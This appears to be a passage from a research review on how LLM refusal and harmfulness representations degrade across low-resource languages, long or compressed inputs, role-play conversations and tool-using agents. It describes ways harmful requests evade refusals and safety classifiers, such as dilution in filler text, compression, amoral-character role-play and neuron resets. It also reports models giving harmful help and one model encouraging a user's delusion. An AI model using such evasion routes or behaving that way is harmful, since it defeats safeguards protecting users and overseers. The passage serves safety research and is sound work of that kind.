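Amharic in Qwen is again the extreme case. The classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but for 52.1% of all harmful prompts, Qwen did not refuse even though the classifier had flagged the prompt and the method had steered the model. Some of these prompts might have needed stronger steering than the fixed λ, and some of the replies may be garbled. Only the remaining cases would count against the weak-signal explanation.

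Prompts with local content show the same gap between detection and refusal. Aziz and colleagues used IndoSafety, a test that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The unmodified models refused between 6% and 16% of its harmful prompts. Steering with the classifier raised this to 68% for Qwen, 89% for Gemma and 60% for Llama. The added direction was less likely to produce a refusal on prompts about regionally sensitive subjects. The classifiers missed only 2% to 3% of these prompts, but Qwen failed to refuse 39% of them, and Llama 50%, even after the classifier had flagged them and the method had added the direction.

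### A much weaker signal in four African languages

In August 2026, Oppong and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion from a study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Native speakers corrected machine translations of Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a model should decline, and then rewrote them as people in their communities would ask them. The researchers asked whether harmful prompts in these languages still produce the harmful-harmless difference seen in English, and whether local phrasing weakens it further.

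The table gives the retained component at layer 16, first for the literal translations and then for the localised versions.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% / 1.9% | −0.6% / −2.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% | 3.7% / 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | 5.8% / 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% / 0.5% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.1% / −2.3% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

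Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English gap, and half of the 24 values were negative. Local phrasing made little difference. The cosine between the directions for literal and localised prompts was at least 0.95 in every case.

The main analysis does not measure behaviour. The researchers avoided AI judges because they consider them unreliable in these languages. They also calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusal phrases, which averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. They give no equivalent figure for English prompts, and the measure misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language. The probability averaged about 0.2% across the three models in Swahili, while Aziz and colleagues, using a judge, found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts. The two studies used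 different prompts, but such a large gap suggests that the list misses most refusals.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the requests. Native speakers who read the outputs reported corrupted script in Amharic and heavy repetition in Twi. Mistral produced the compliant Swahili reply that Oppong and colleagues take as proof of understanding, yet their notes describe the model's understanding of the localised prompt as "limited". Some of the failures may therefore begin with poor comprehension, before any question of refusal arises.

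### Whether the two findings can both be true

As the shrinkage case showed, a small retained component can coexist with a high AUC, but only within limits. Let G be the gap between average harmful and harmless scores in English, and R the retained component, so that the gap in the other language is RG. If both groups have standard deviation σ along the English direction, the bell-curve formula for AUC becomes:

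AUC = Φ( RG / (σ√2) )

An AUC of 0.85 requires a gap of about 1.5σ. If R is 27%, as for Swahili in Llama, the English gap must be 5.4σ, which is plausible for two well-separated groups. If R is 10%, the English gap must be about 15σ, and if R is 1%, about 147σ. Shrinkage could reconcile the larger retained components with the AUCs, but the smallest would require an implausibly wide gap in English or a much narrower spread of scores in the other language.

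Shrinkage cannot explain the negative values. A negative R means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, which puts the AUC below 0.5 under the same assumptions. Both studies cover Swahili and Amharic in Qwen and Llama. For literal translations, Oppong and colleagues report a negative component in three of these four pairs of language and model. Aziz and colleagues report AUCs far above chance in all four, so the two studies' measurements must differ in some way.

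| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in common | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The same versions |
| Layer | 15 in Qwen, 10 in Llama | 16 in both |
| Source of the direction | Ten high-resource languages | English |
| Harmful prompts | Machine translations of safety-test prompts | Do-Not-Answer questions, corrected by native speakers |
| Harmless prompts | Translations of the same instructions in every language | A different dataset for almost every language |

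Two of the three conflicts occur in Qwen, where the choice of layer is a poor explanation because the studies are only one layer apart. It could matter in Llama, where they are six layers apart. The source of the direction probably matters less, because Wang and colleagues found that the directions of high-resource languages are roughly parallel.

The harmless prompts are the most likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took English ones from a prompt-safety dataset, Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and those for the other three languages from versions of Aya, a multilingual set of instructions. Their difference for a given language therefore has two parts:

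μ(harmful) − μ(unrelated harmless) = [μ(harmful) − μ(matched harmless)] + [μ(matched harmless) − μ(unrelated harmless)]

Here "matched" means harmless prompts of the same kind as those used for English. The first bracket is the effect of harm, and the second is a difference between two kinds of harmless text. In the shrinkage case of the worked example, the English gap was 4, and in the new language harmful prompts scored 1 and matched harmless ones 0.2, so the retained component was (1 − 0.2)/4, or 20%. If the researcher had instead used unrelated harmless text with an average score of 1.1, the result would have been (1 − 1.1)/4, or −2.5%, even though the model's separation of harmful from matched harmless prompts would not have changed.

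The same problem could explain why literal and localised prompts gave almost identical directions. Both calculations subtract the same harmless average. If that average lies far from both sets of harmful prompts, the two differences will be nearly parallel whatever effect the local phrasing had.

The harmful prompts may also contribute. Do-Not-Answer includes mild cases, such as asking a chatbot to prescribe medication, which may produce a weaker signal than the blunter requests in PolyRefuse. On IndoSafety, Aziz and colleagues' classifiers performed worst on prompts involving privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots. The classifiers' high AUCs might not hold for subtler requests in natural Swahili or Amharic.

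One experiment could settle most of this. It would compare both sets of harmful prompts with both sets of harmless ones in the two shared models, at every layer and along both the English and the pooled direction. Researchers would calculate the AUC and the retained component from the same scores, and native speakers would label the replies. If the negative values disappear once the harmless prompts are translations of the English ones, the baseline caused the conflict. If they remain, the high AUCs depend on something particular to PolyRefuse. For now, Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they matched their prompts across languages and showed that their direction changes refusal. In the languages they tested, the models usually recognise harm to some degree, even where they rarely refuse.

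### Shared parts of the refusal mechanism

Evidence from individual neurons supports a common mechanism. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied English and nine other languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They looked for MLP neurons that contributed strongly to refusals of harmful prompts but not to ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together specifically on harmful prompts, or if resetting one changed the other more than resetting a random neuron did. They call these links a language's safety pathways.

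Each language's pathways share some neurons with the English ones. In Llama and Qwen3, the researchers replaced the activations of these shared neurons with their averages on harmless prompts, then gave the models a translated set of harmful requests. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 31% to 53% in Llama and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons changed the rates by about 0.2 percentage points. When these models do refuse in other languages, they seem to rely heavily on the same components as in English.

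The researchers chose the neurons using text that already contained a refusal, so the pathways may have more to do with producing refusals than with recognising harm. That would fit with harm being represented too weakly to trigger a common mechanism. In Qwen3, however, resetting all of a language's pathways led to an attack success rate of 83%, compared with 92% from resetting only the shared part. This is puzzling because, if each neuron simply added to refusal, the larger reset should have weakened refusal more.

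Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters in the English pathways, under 1% of each model, on English refusals and their translations. In Llama, the success rate of harmful Swahili requests on one test fell from 48.6% to 1.4%. Training the same parameters on English alone worked less well. On MultiJail, a set of unsafe requests translated by native speakers, 23.4% of attacks on Qwen3 succeeded after English-only training, compared with 8.3% after training that included other languages. So even with a shared mechanism, adding examples in the languages where the model was failing helped, as the coverage explanation would predict.

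### The assistant state in 31 languages

Low-resource languages also shift a model's broader character. In November 2026 Yoo and colleagues computed a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, following Lu and colleagues' method with 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743.

Sampling noise accounts for little of this. Two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886, against the baseline of 0.969 for English. If the noise in each estimate is independent, one can correct for it by dividing by the square root of the product of these two figures:

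0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

The Swahili axis would still point in a very different direction from the English one.

Similarity to English rose with a language's share of web pages in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.774, where 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly. The length of the axis followed web share even more closely, at 0.904, so the default assistant and the other characters lie closer together in low-resource languages. The correlation with similarity was weaker in Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.482. Part of the pattern may arise because models split text in rarer languages into more tokens. Web share still predicted similarity after the researchers allowed for this, but so did the number of tokens.

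Translation quality is a more serious problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, translated all the roles and questions, and no native speaker checked the results. In high-resource languages 82% of replies stayed fully in role, compared with 38% in low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues recalculated the axes using every reply, including those not fully in role, and the correlations hardly changed. Discarding replies therefore had little effect, but a poorly translated role description could still weaken the character the model adopts, which would weaken the axis too.

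Yoo and colleagues compared each language's average default state with an activation-capping floor calibrated in English, and only English lay above the floor. In the other 30 languages, the cap would alter the model's activations even in its default state, with the largest changes in low-resource languages. This is the offset problem from the worked example, and each language may again need its own threshold.

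The difference in direction mattered much less for behaviour. The researchers combined harmful requests in nine languages with an attack that asks the model to play an amoral character. Without steering, the model gave clear harmful help in 51.1% of cases. Strong steering towards the assistant state reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away from it raised the rate to as much as 57.7%. Steering away along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering away along the English axis. This difference is statistically reliable but small, given how much some of the axes differ in direction.

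The model's activations may also need to move less in low-resource languages before it gives harmful answers. Yoo and colleagues measured how far the activations had moved from the default state, along the English axis, in replies that clearly gave harmful help. As a fraction of the typical size of an activation, the distance averaged 0.080 in high-resource languages and 0.057 in low-resource ones. These averages come from only two high-resource and three low-resource languages, and the confidence intervals overlap.

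Chinese is an exception. It has one of the largest shares of web pages in the study, yet its axis has a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. The Chinese axis is also the longest, and the Chinese default state is closer to the English assistant end than the default state of any other non-English language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese developer trained it on more Chinese text than web share implies, and that its Chinese persona may include following rules on political subjects, but they could not test either idea. Without steering, the role-play attack never produced clearly harmful help in Chinese. A model can therefore represent its assistant character quite differently in another language and still resist an attack that works in many others.

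## Long documents and long conversations

Long inputs seem to offer a cleaner test than translation of whether location in activation space matters, because adding text around a request can leave its wording unchanged, but length can affect a model in several ways. It can dilute the request, so that less information about it reaches the point where the model determines its reply. It can put the request further from the reply than was usual in training. A long conversation can also lead the model to take on a different role. Any of these could make a model less likely to refuse, and each would need a different fix.

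### Dilution, distance and competing text

Attention gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If s* is the score of the relevant token and sⱼ are the scores of the others, the relevant token's share is:

a* = exp(s*) / ( exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ) )

Suppose there are N filler tokens and each scores Δ below the relevant one. Then:

a* = 1 / (1 + N·exp(−Δ))

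With Δ = 12, the relevant token's share falls from 0.99 to 0.84 as the filler grows from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens. With Δ = 8, it falls from 0.75 to 0.09. Filler does much more damage when the relevant text stands out less. If just one other token scores as high as the relevant one, the relevant token's share falls below half, which at Δ = 12 is worse than the effect of 30,000 tokens of filler.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested this idea on five open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. When similar sentences about secret codes replaced the filler, accuracy fell to 11–21%. Across the five models, attention to the relevant sentence explained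 35% to 58% of the variation in a measure of lost accuracy, while length (on a logarithmic scale) explained 2% to 8%.

Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the same river a different code. A question about a river with two codes has no single right answer, so these inputs had changed in meaning as well as length.

The effect of distance is harder to isolate. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the facts of a problem and the question about them. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Masking the inserted tokens stops a model from attending to them but leaves the gap in position, and models still did worse.

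Liu tried masking on the secret-code task. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time when it could attend to the filler, but only 48% to 54% of the time when it couldn't. A masked gap is unlike anything in a model's training, so this drop is a poor estimate of how much ordinary length reduces accuracy. It does show that unusual positions can cause failures without dilution, because masked tokens receive no attention.

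### Padding around a harmful task

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested how padding affects refusal. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model with simulated tools receives harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. To limit failures from lack of skill, they chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of random tokens, fiction, text related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks, before or after the task.

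Random tokens added after the task had opposite effects on refusal rates in different models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. With padding, its rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the input neared the limit of the model's context window, then rose sharply.

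These changes seem to extend beyond safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. Grok also did much worse on harmful tasks between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate did not mean it did more harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. A model might well refuse because it can no longer follow the task.

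Models also sometimes refused only after using a tool, and in Grok these late refusals made up a larger proportion of all refusals as the context grew. An agent that refuses at that stage may already have gathered the information a user wanted.

The effect of padding sometimes depended on its position and content as well as its length. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the point where the model began to act. This suggests that distance contributes to the problem. GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction and worst with descriptions of other tasks, as one would expect if text similar to the task competes with it for attention. However, the study did not measure activations, and the companies that served the models may have applied their own safety filters, so it can't show whether the harmful tasks moved to a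 different region of activation space.

### Why safety classifiers miss harm in long text

Many developers run a separate classifier, or guardrail, that labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. They placed short safe and unsafe passages in Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Unsafe recall, the share of unsafe passages that a classifier labels unsafe, fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while safe recall fell by only 1.3 points.

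The averages combine very different results from individual models. WildGuard-7B caught 86.4% of unsafe passages at the shortest length and 0.1% at the longest, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B went from 83.7% to 68.9%. Some models also failed to produce usable verdicts. At the longest length, almost 40% of WildGuard's outputs fitted neither label, which the researchers counted as errors.

Chen and colleagues made a second set of inputs by repeating each unsafe passage until it filled the whole text, so that they could separate the effect of dilution from the effect of length.

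| Input | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

If the repeated text shows the effect of length alone, dilution accounts for the other 33 points, or about two-thirds of the loss. This split is approximate. Repeating a passage a hundred times gives a classifier many chances to detect it, which could hide some of the effect of length. But such repetitive text is also unusual and might cause errors that ordinary long documents would not.

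The researchers then traced the loss through six of the classifiers. They measured how much attention the last token of the input, where the model forms its verdict, gave to the unsafe passage. As the text grew 128 times longer, this share fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1, so the classifiers still picked out the passage to a considerable extent. They also measured the margin between the two possible verdicts:

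margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

Here ℓ is the raw score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. The model answers "unsafe" when the margin is positive. Margins for unsafe passages shrank as the filler got longer, and in several models many became negative. With repeated passages, attention to the unsafe text did not fall, and most models' margins held steady or rose.

Attention, margin and recall remained correlated after the researchers controlled for length, but interventions provide stronger evidence of cause. At lengths of about 8,000 words and above, the six classifiers caught 47.8% of unsafe passages. When the researchers hid all the filler, recall rose to 70.2%. When they hid the passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, it fell to 24.0%. They also identified the 5% of attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) that most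 consistently singled out unsafe passages. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to random heads slightly lowered it. These heads contribute to recall, but boosting them raised it much less than hiding the filler did.

The position of an unsafe prompt also matters. With about 16,000 words of text, classifiers were 30.9 points better at catching one at the beginning or end than one in between. The amount of filler was the same in each case, so dilution can't explain the difference.

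Neutral filler made these classifiers much worse but barely affected results on Liu's secret-code task. This may be because a question about the river's code repeats the words of the sentence that answers it, so that sentence can stand out sharply. By contrast, a safety classifier has to find harm of any kind, without specific words to match. In the formula for a*, Δ would then be smaller for the classifier, so the same filler would take a larger share of attention. But filler on a similar subject helped slightly, with classifiers catching between 1.7 and 4.5 points more unsafe passages.

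Since dilution does most of the damage, an obvious remedy is to divide the text into short segments and flag it if any segment is unsafe. With a method that chose the segment size for each length, the six classifiers' average F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0. But every segment is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless segment in 1,000, it will flag 12% of harmless documents with 128 segments:

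1 − 0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 0.12

Chen and colleagues removed any piece of their Wikipedia text that a set of guardrails flagged, so false alarms were probably rarer in the main test than they would be in use. Checking segments separately would also miss harm that is visible only when distant parts of a document are read together.

In this experiment the unsafe passage keeps its meaning and wording, but the model's verdict changes. This resembles the weak-signal explanation, since the evidence of harm still reaches the decision, but less of it. However, the researchers measured attention and verdict scores and did not compare activations with a harmfulness direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) shows a sign of something similar in a chat model. As the reasoning before the answer gets longer, the projection of harmful requests onto the refusal direction falls, while that of harmless requests hardly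 changes.

### Compressed requests

Long inputs take a lot of computation to process, so some systems use an encoder to compress text into a small set of vectors, which the language model receives instead of the tokens. Developers train these encoders to preserve content. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) argue that encoders trained this way preserve what a request means but lose the features that make a model refuse it.

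They tested two kinds of encoder, ICAE and ARC, on 156 harmful prompts.

| Model | Encoder | Refused as text | Refused when compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Refusals also fell on two public sets of harmful prompts. Nguyen and Lin trained a probe on uncompressed prompts to predict whether Llama-2 and Mistral v0.2 would refuse. Harmful prompts that the models refused as text had clearly positive projections along the probe's direction. After compression, the projections became negative, like those of prompts that the models answer.

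This fits the argument well for Mistral but poorly for Llama-2, which still refused 85.9% of harmful prompts after compression. If the projection still tracked refusal, Llama-2 should have stopped refusing most of them. The direction probably relates to refusal differently when the input is compressed, so the drop in projection may not have caused the models to comply.

It's also unclear how much of the prompts' meaning survived compression. The paper calls reconstruction highly accurate but gives no score. In one example, a compressed request about blackmail received an answer about blackmail, so the encoder preserved the meaning of at least some requests. But many of the prompts came in pairs that differed mainly in intent, such as one about detecting fraud and one about committing it. If the encoder blurred this distinction, the model would give harmless answers to harmful prompts, and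 the judge could count these as failures to refuse.

The researchers could restore refusal by changing the compressed vectors. They compressed each prompt twice, once as written and once with an added remark that it violated the model's safety guidelines, and averaged the difference between the two versions, Δ. They also trained a classifier to estimate the probability pₖ that vector k came from a harmful prompt, and then changed each vector mₖ as follows:

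mₖ ← mₖ + α pₖ Δₖ

At the highest strength, α = 2, Mistral's refusals on one public test rose from 16.5% to 57.5%, the same rate as for uncompressed text. Harmless prompts in the researchers' own set still received almost no refusals. The classifier must therefore have been able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after compression, which supports the claim that relevant content survived. The restored refusals are weaker evidence about what compression removed, because the added vector carries something like a warning that the request breaks the rules, and such a warning might increase refusals whether or not the original signal was intact.

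The prompts were short, so the experiment tested the effect of the input's form, not its length. Systems that use compression usually compress a long document and leave the user's request as text, so refusals might not drop in the same way in those systems.

### How a direction can reverse during a conversation

A short conversation can change how a model represents a question. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, found reversals in role-play, and their method shows what kind of change occurred.

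They began with yes/no questions, half of which had the true answer "yes". Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then trained a classifier on the generic questions to find a direction that separates true answers from false ones. This method shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not choose.

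If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q, the margin over a set of questions is:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer) ]

For example, a question with scores of 3 for the true answer and −2 for the false one contributes 5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the contribution becomes −3, and the classifier ranks the false answer as more factual. An equal shift in both scores cancels out, as it does with AUC. One conversation did shift all the answers somewhat towards "non-factual", but the true and false answers also switched order.

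Lampinen and colleagues first tested a conversation in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and two example questions were answered wrongly. The margin on new factual questions became negative. The direction may therefore never have represented truth, only whichever answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the classifier's training data, so that the new direction had to identify true answers both in normal conditions and when the model was told to give false ones.

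They then applied this stricter direction to two longer conversations. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions related to each conversation became negative. The model's answers changed similarly, as this accuracy table shows.

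| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Gemma had not written its side of either conversation. The researchers replayed scripts from elsewhere as though it had, which makes this off-policy text. The result was similar when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In another script, two AIs argue about whether they are conscious, and the representations switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Such quick reversals are hard to explain by text building up over the conversation, but they make sense if the representation follows the role.

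The margin hardly changed after Gemma instead appeared to write a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. Stories and role-play may be less distinct inside other models. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identifies internal features that are almost inactive when a model answers as the Assistant but active in both role-play and stories, and finds that steering these features moves the model between its assistant and role-play states.

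A direction that changes meaning is a problem for steering as well as monitoring. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, measured just before the answer. Steering along it made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when no conversation came first, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. It still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works in one long context may fail in another.

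Some directions are more stable. In *Don't Ask* (2026), probes for four states that instructions can induce, such as interest and impulsivity, still distinguished high from low levels between the second and tenth turns of a conversation. This held in 31 of 32 combinations of model and state, although two of the probes became slightly less sensitive. Lampinen and colleagues also studied only a few conversations, and the effect they found was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

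### Conversations that move a model away from its assistant state

Lu and colleagues tracked models' positions on the Assistant Axis during ordinary-looking conversations. Another model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of three open models, about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. The models stayed close to their default state when the topic was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the topic was emotional problems or AI, although the simulated user was not trying to break any rules.

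The researchers predicted the model's next position on the axis from the text of each user message. The message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Position therefore depends heavily on the user's latest message. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near its assistant state, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away.

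One case shows that the movement can reverse. When instructed to play a broker who helps people with insider trading, Qwen3-32B gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations about investing, its position returned to the assistant range. In half of the repeated runs, it then refused to help with a fake passport.

Other evidence suggests that earlier turns also affect the safety of a model's replies. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of depth. Much later in the conversations, more of the simulated user's messages were harmless, but the model's replies did not become correspondingly safer. The earlier harmful requests and replies were still in the context and may have influenced the model. The simulated user may also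 have pursued the same harmful aim indirectly through some of the apparently harmless messages.

Models can also drift while coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially from their usual assistant manner, compared with the same models given filler. Shortening the session record by compacting the context did not reliably reverse the drift, but a single reminder of the intended manner largely did. The sessions were much longer than the conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated. The study also assessed behaviour, so its results don't establish that the models moved along the Assistant Axis.

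### Activation capping and its costs

If distance from the assistant state makes harmful replies more likely, one can try to limit the distance. Activation capping does this with a floor, τ. With v as a vector of length 1 along the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues changed each activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the floor is 10 and an activation has a projection of 6, the minimum is −4, so the formula adds 4v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. The researchers applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

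Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with instructions to play a character likely to answer it. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. In one simulated conversation without capping, Qwen told a user with worried relatives that he or she was "touching the edges of something real". With capping, it expressed doubt about the user's theory of AI consciousness and encouraged healthier behaviour.

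Lu and colleagues probably underestimate how much capping reduces the model's abilities. They tried many combinations of layers and floors and chose the best one using the same harmful prompts and ability tests on which they report results. The best floor was close to the default assistant's average projection. Many activations in ordinary replies must fall below such a floor, so capping changes them as well as rare extremes.

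None of the four ability tests measured fiction or role-play, where users may want the model to leave its assistant state. Other kinds of steering often have unintended effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, most often by making replies more or less elaborate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which later used capping on a different problem, also describes a trade-off, since a stronger effect requires changing more of the model's activations. Yoo and colleagues found that a floor calibrated in English suits other languages poorly.

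Lu and colleagues did not study frontier models or models that reason at length before answering. The method also depends on the axis keeping the same meaning throughout a conversation, and the reversals in Gemma make that less certain.

### The same question in a different context

A change in representation counts as drift only if the meaning of the input stays the same, and in conversations the meaning rarely does. For example, "Do you experience qualia?" has the same words before and after a role-play, but afterwards "you" may refer to the character. The model could then represent "yes" as true of the character without any change in how it represents facts about itself.

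In one experiment, Lu and colleagues came closer to keeping the request fixed. They first had a model answer an unrelated question in one of 275 roles, and then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. The further its first reply was from the assistant state, the more often it answered the harmful questions. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role mattered too. The angel and demon roles were similarly far from the assistant state, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. The harmful questions were the same across roles, but the instructions about whom to play differed, and these could explain both the model's position and its answers.

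When the earlier turn is harmless and sets no role, the signal for refusal seems to change little. *ALTSTEER* (2026) puts a harmless question on a related topic, and the model's answer, before a harmful request. A detector that reads the model's activations for signs of refusal responded to 93.0% of the requests when they came alone and 89.5% when they came after the harmless exchange. This is a mild test because it adds only one short exchange, but the request is the same in both cases. The generic questions in Gemma's conversations gave a similar result. Their meaning also stayed the same, and their margin was roughly preserved through much longer exchanges.

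The best sign of drift in a conversation comes from the end of a role-play. Lampinen and colleagues added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user revealed that it had been an evaluation and asked the AI to review its replies. In the script, the AI then criticised them. A question about chakras should now have its ordinary meaning again, and the margin did move back towards the true answers. But it did not become clearly positive, so some of the displacement persisted after the apparent reason for it had gone. This was a single conversation about factual claims, and nobody has yet reported an equivalent test measuring refusal of a harmful request.

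## Agents and whether a task with tools means the same as a chat request

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to send emails, edit files or make payments. Models tend to refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools than when they can only reply in text. Representational drift is one possible reason, because the record of an agent's work looks very different from a chat. But asking a model to move money means something different from asking it how to move money, and when two inputs differ in meaning, a difference in behaviour is not evidence of drift.

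### What an agent reads and writes

An agent's transcript usually begins with the developer's instructions and a list of tools, followed by the user's task. Each tool's entry, called its schema, gives the tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and the values to use, such as a recipient and a message. A program outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the transcript. The model then reads the longer transcript and writes either another call or a final answer.

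A model generates a tool call the same way it generates a sentence, one token at a time. But developers did much of their safety training on chats, where a refusal is a reply in words. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* by Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), for example, Llama-3.1-8B began every refusal of a harmful web task with "I cannot". An agent that has to answer with a tool call may have no natural place for that phrase. Agent transcripts can also be long, and they contain text from web pages, emails and files that neither the user nor the model wrote. Unlike harmful advice, a harmful tool call takes effect as soon as the program runs it, without a person having to act on it.

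### Low refusal rates in agents

In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared refusal rates on two public benchmarks. AdvBench consists of requests for harmful text or information, while AgentHarm, which Hadeliya and colleagues also used, consists of tasks with simulated tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused nearly 90% or more of the AdvBench requests, but GPT-4o-mini refused only 18.2% of the AgentHarm tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 9.1%.

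The two tests contain different requests, so this gap could come from the requests rather than the tools. Agents can also have high refusal rates. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86.4% of the AgentHarm tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also trained three open models on 18,749 examples of tool use in which the correct response was to refuse harmful tasks and complete harmless ones. Across the models, refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from 0–52.8% to 79.5–88.6%. The trained models also refused 2.8–12.5% of harmless tasks. Without the harmful examples, Qwen2.5-7B lost most of the improvement, so practice with tools was not enough. The coverage explanation predicts this result, but the training could also have lowered the threshold at which an existing signal triggers refusal. Instructing Qwen to refuse harmful tasks, without any training, raised its refusals from 21.6% to 44.3%, but the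 same instruction had almost no effect on Ministral-8B.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B on the same prompts with and without a tool for making transfers. The prompts asked the models to transfer money in a simulated bank, under rules that forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Across 1,500 runs, some requests were plain and others added a complication, such as an emergency or a claim of authority.

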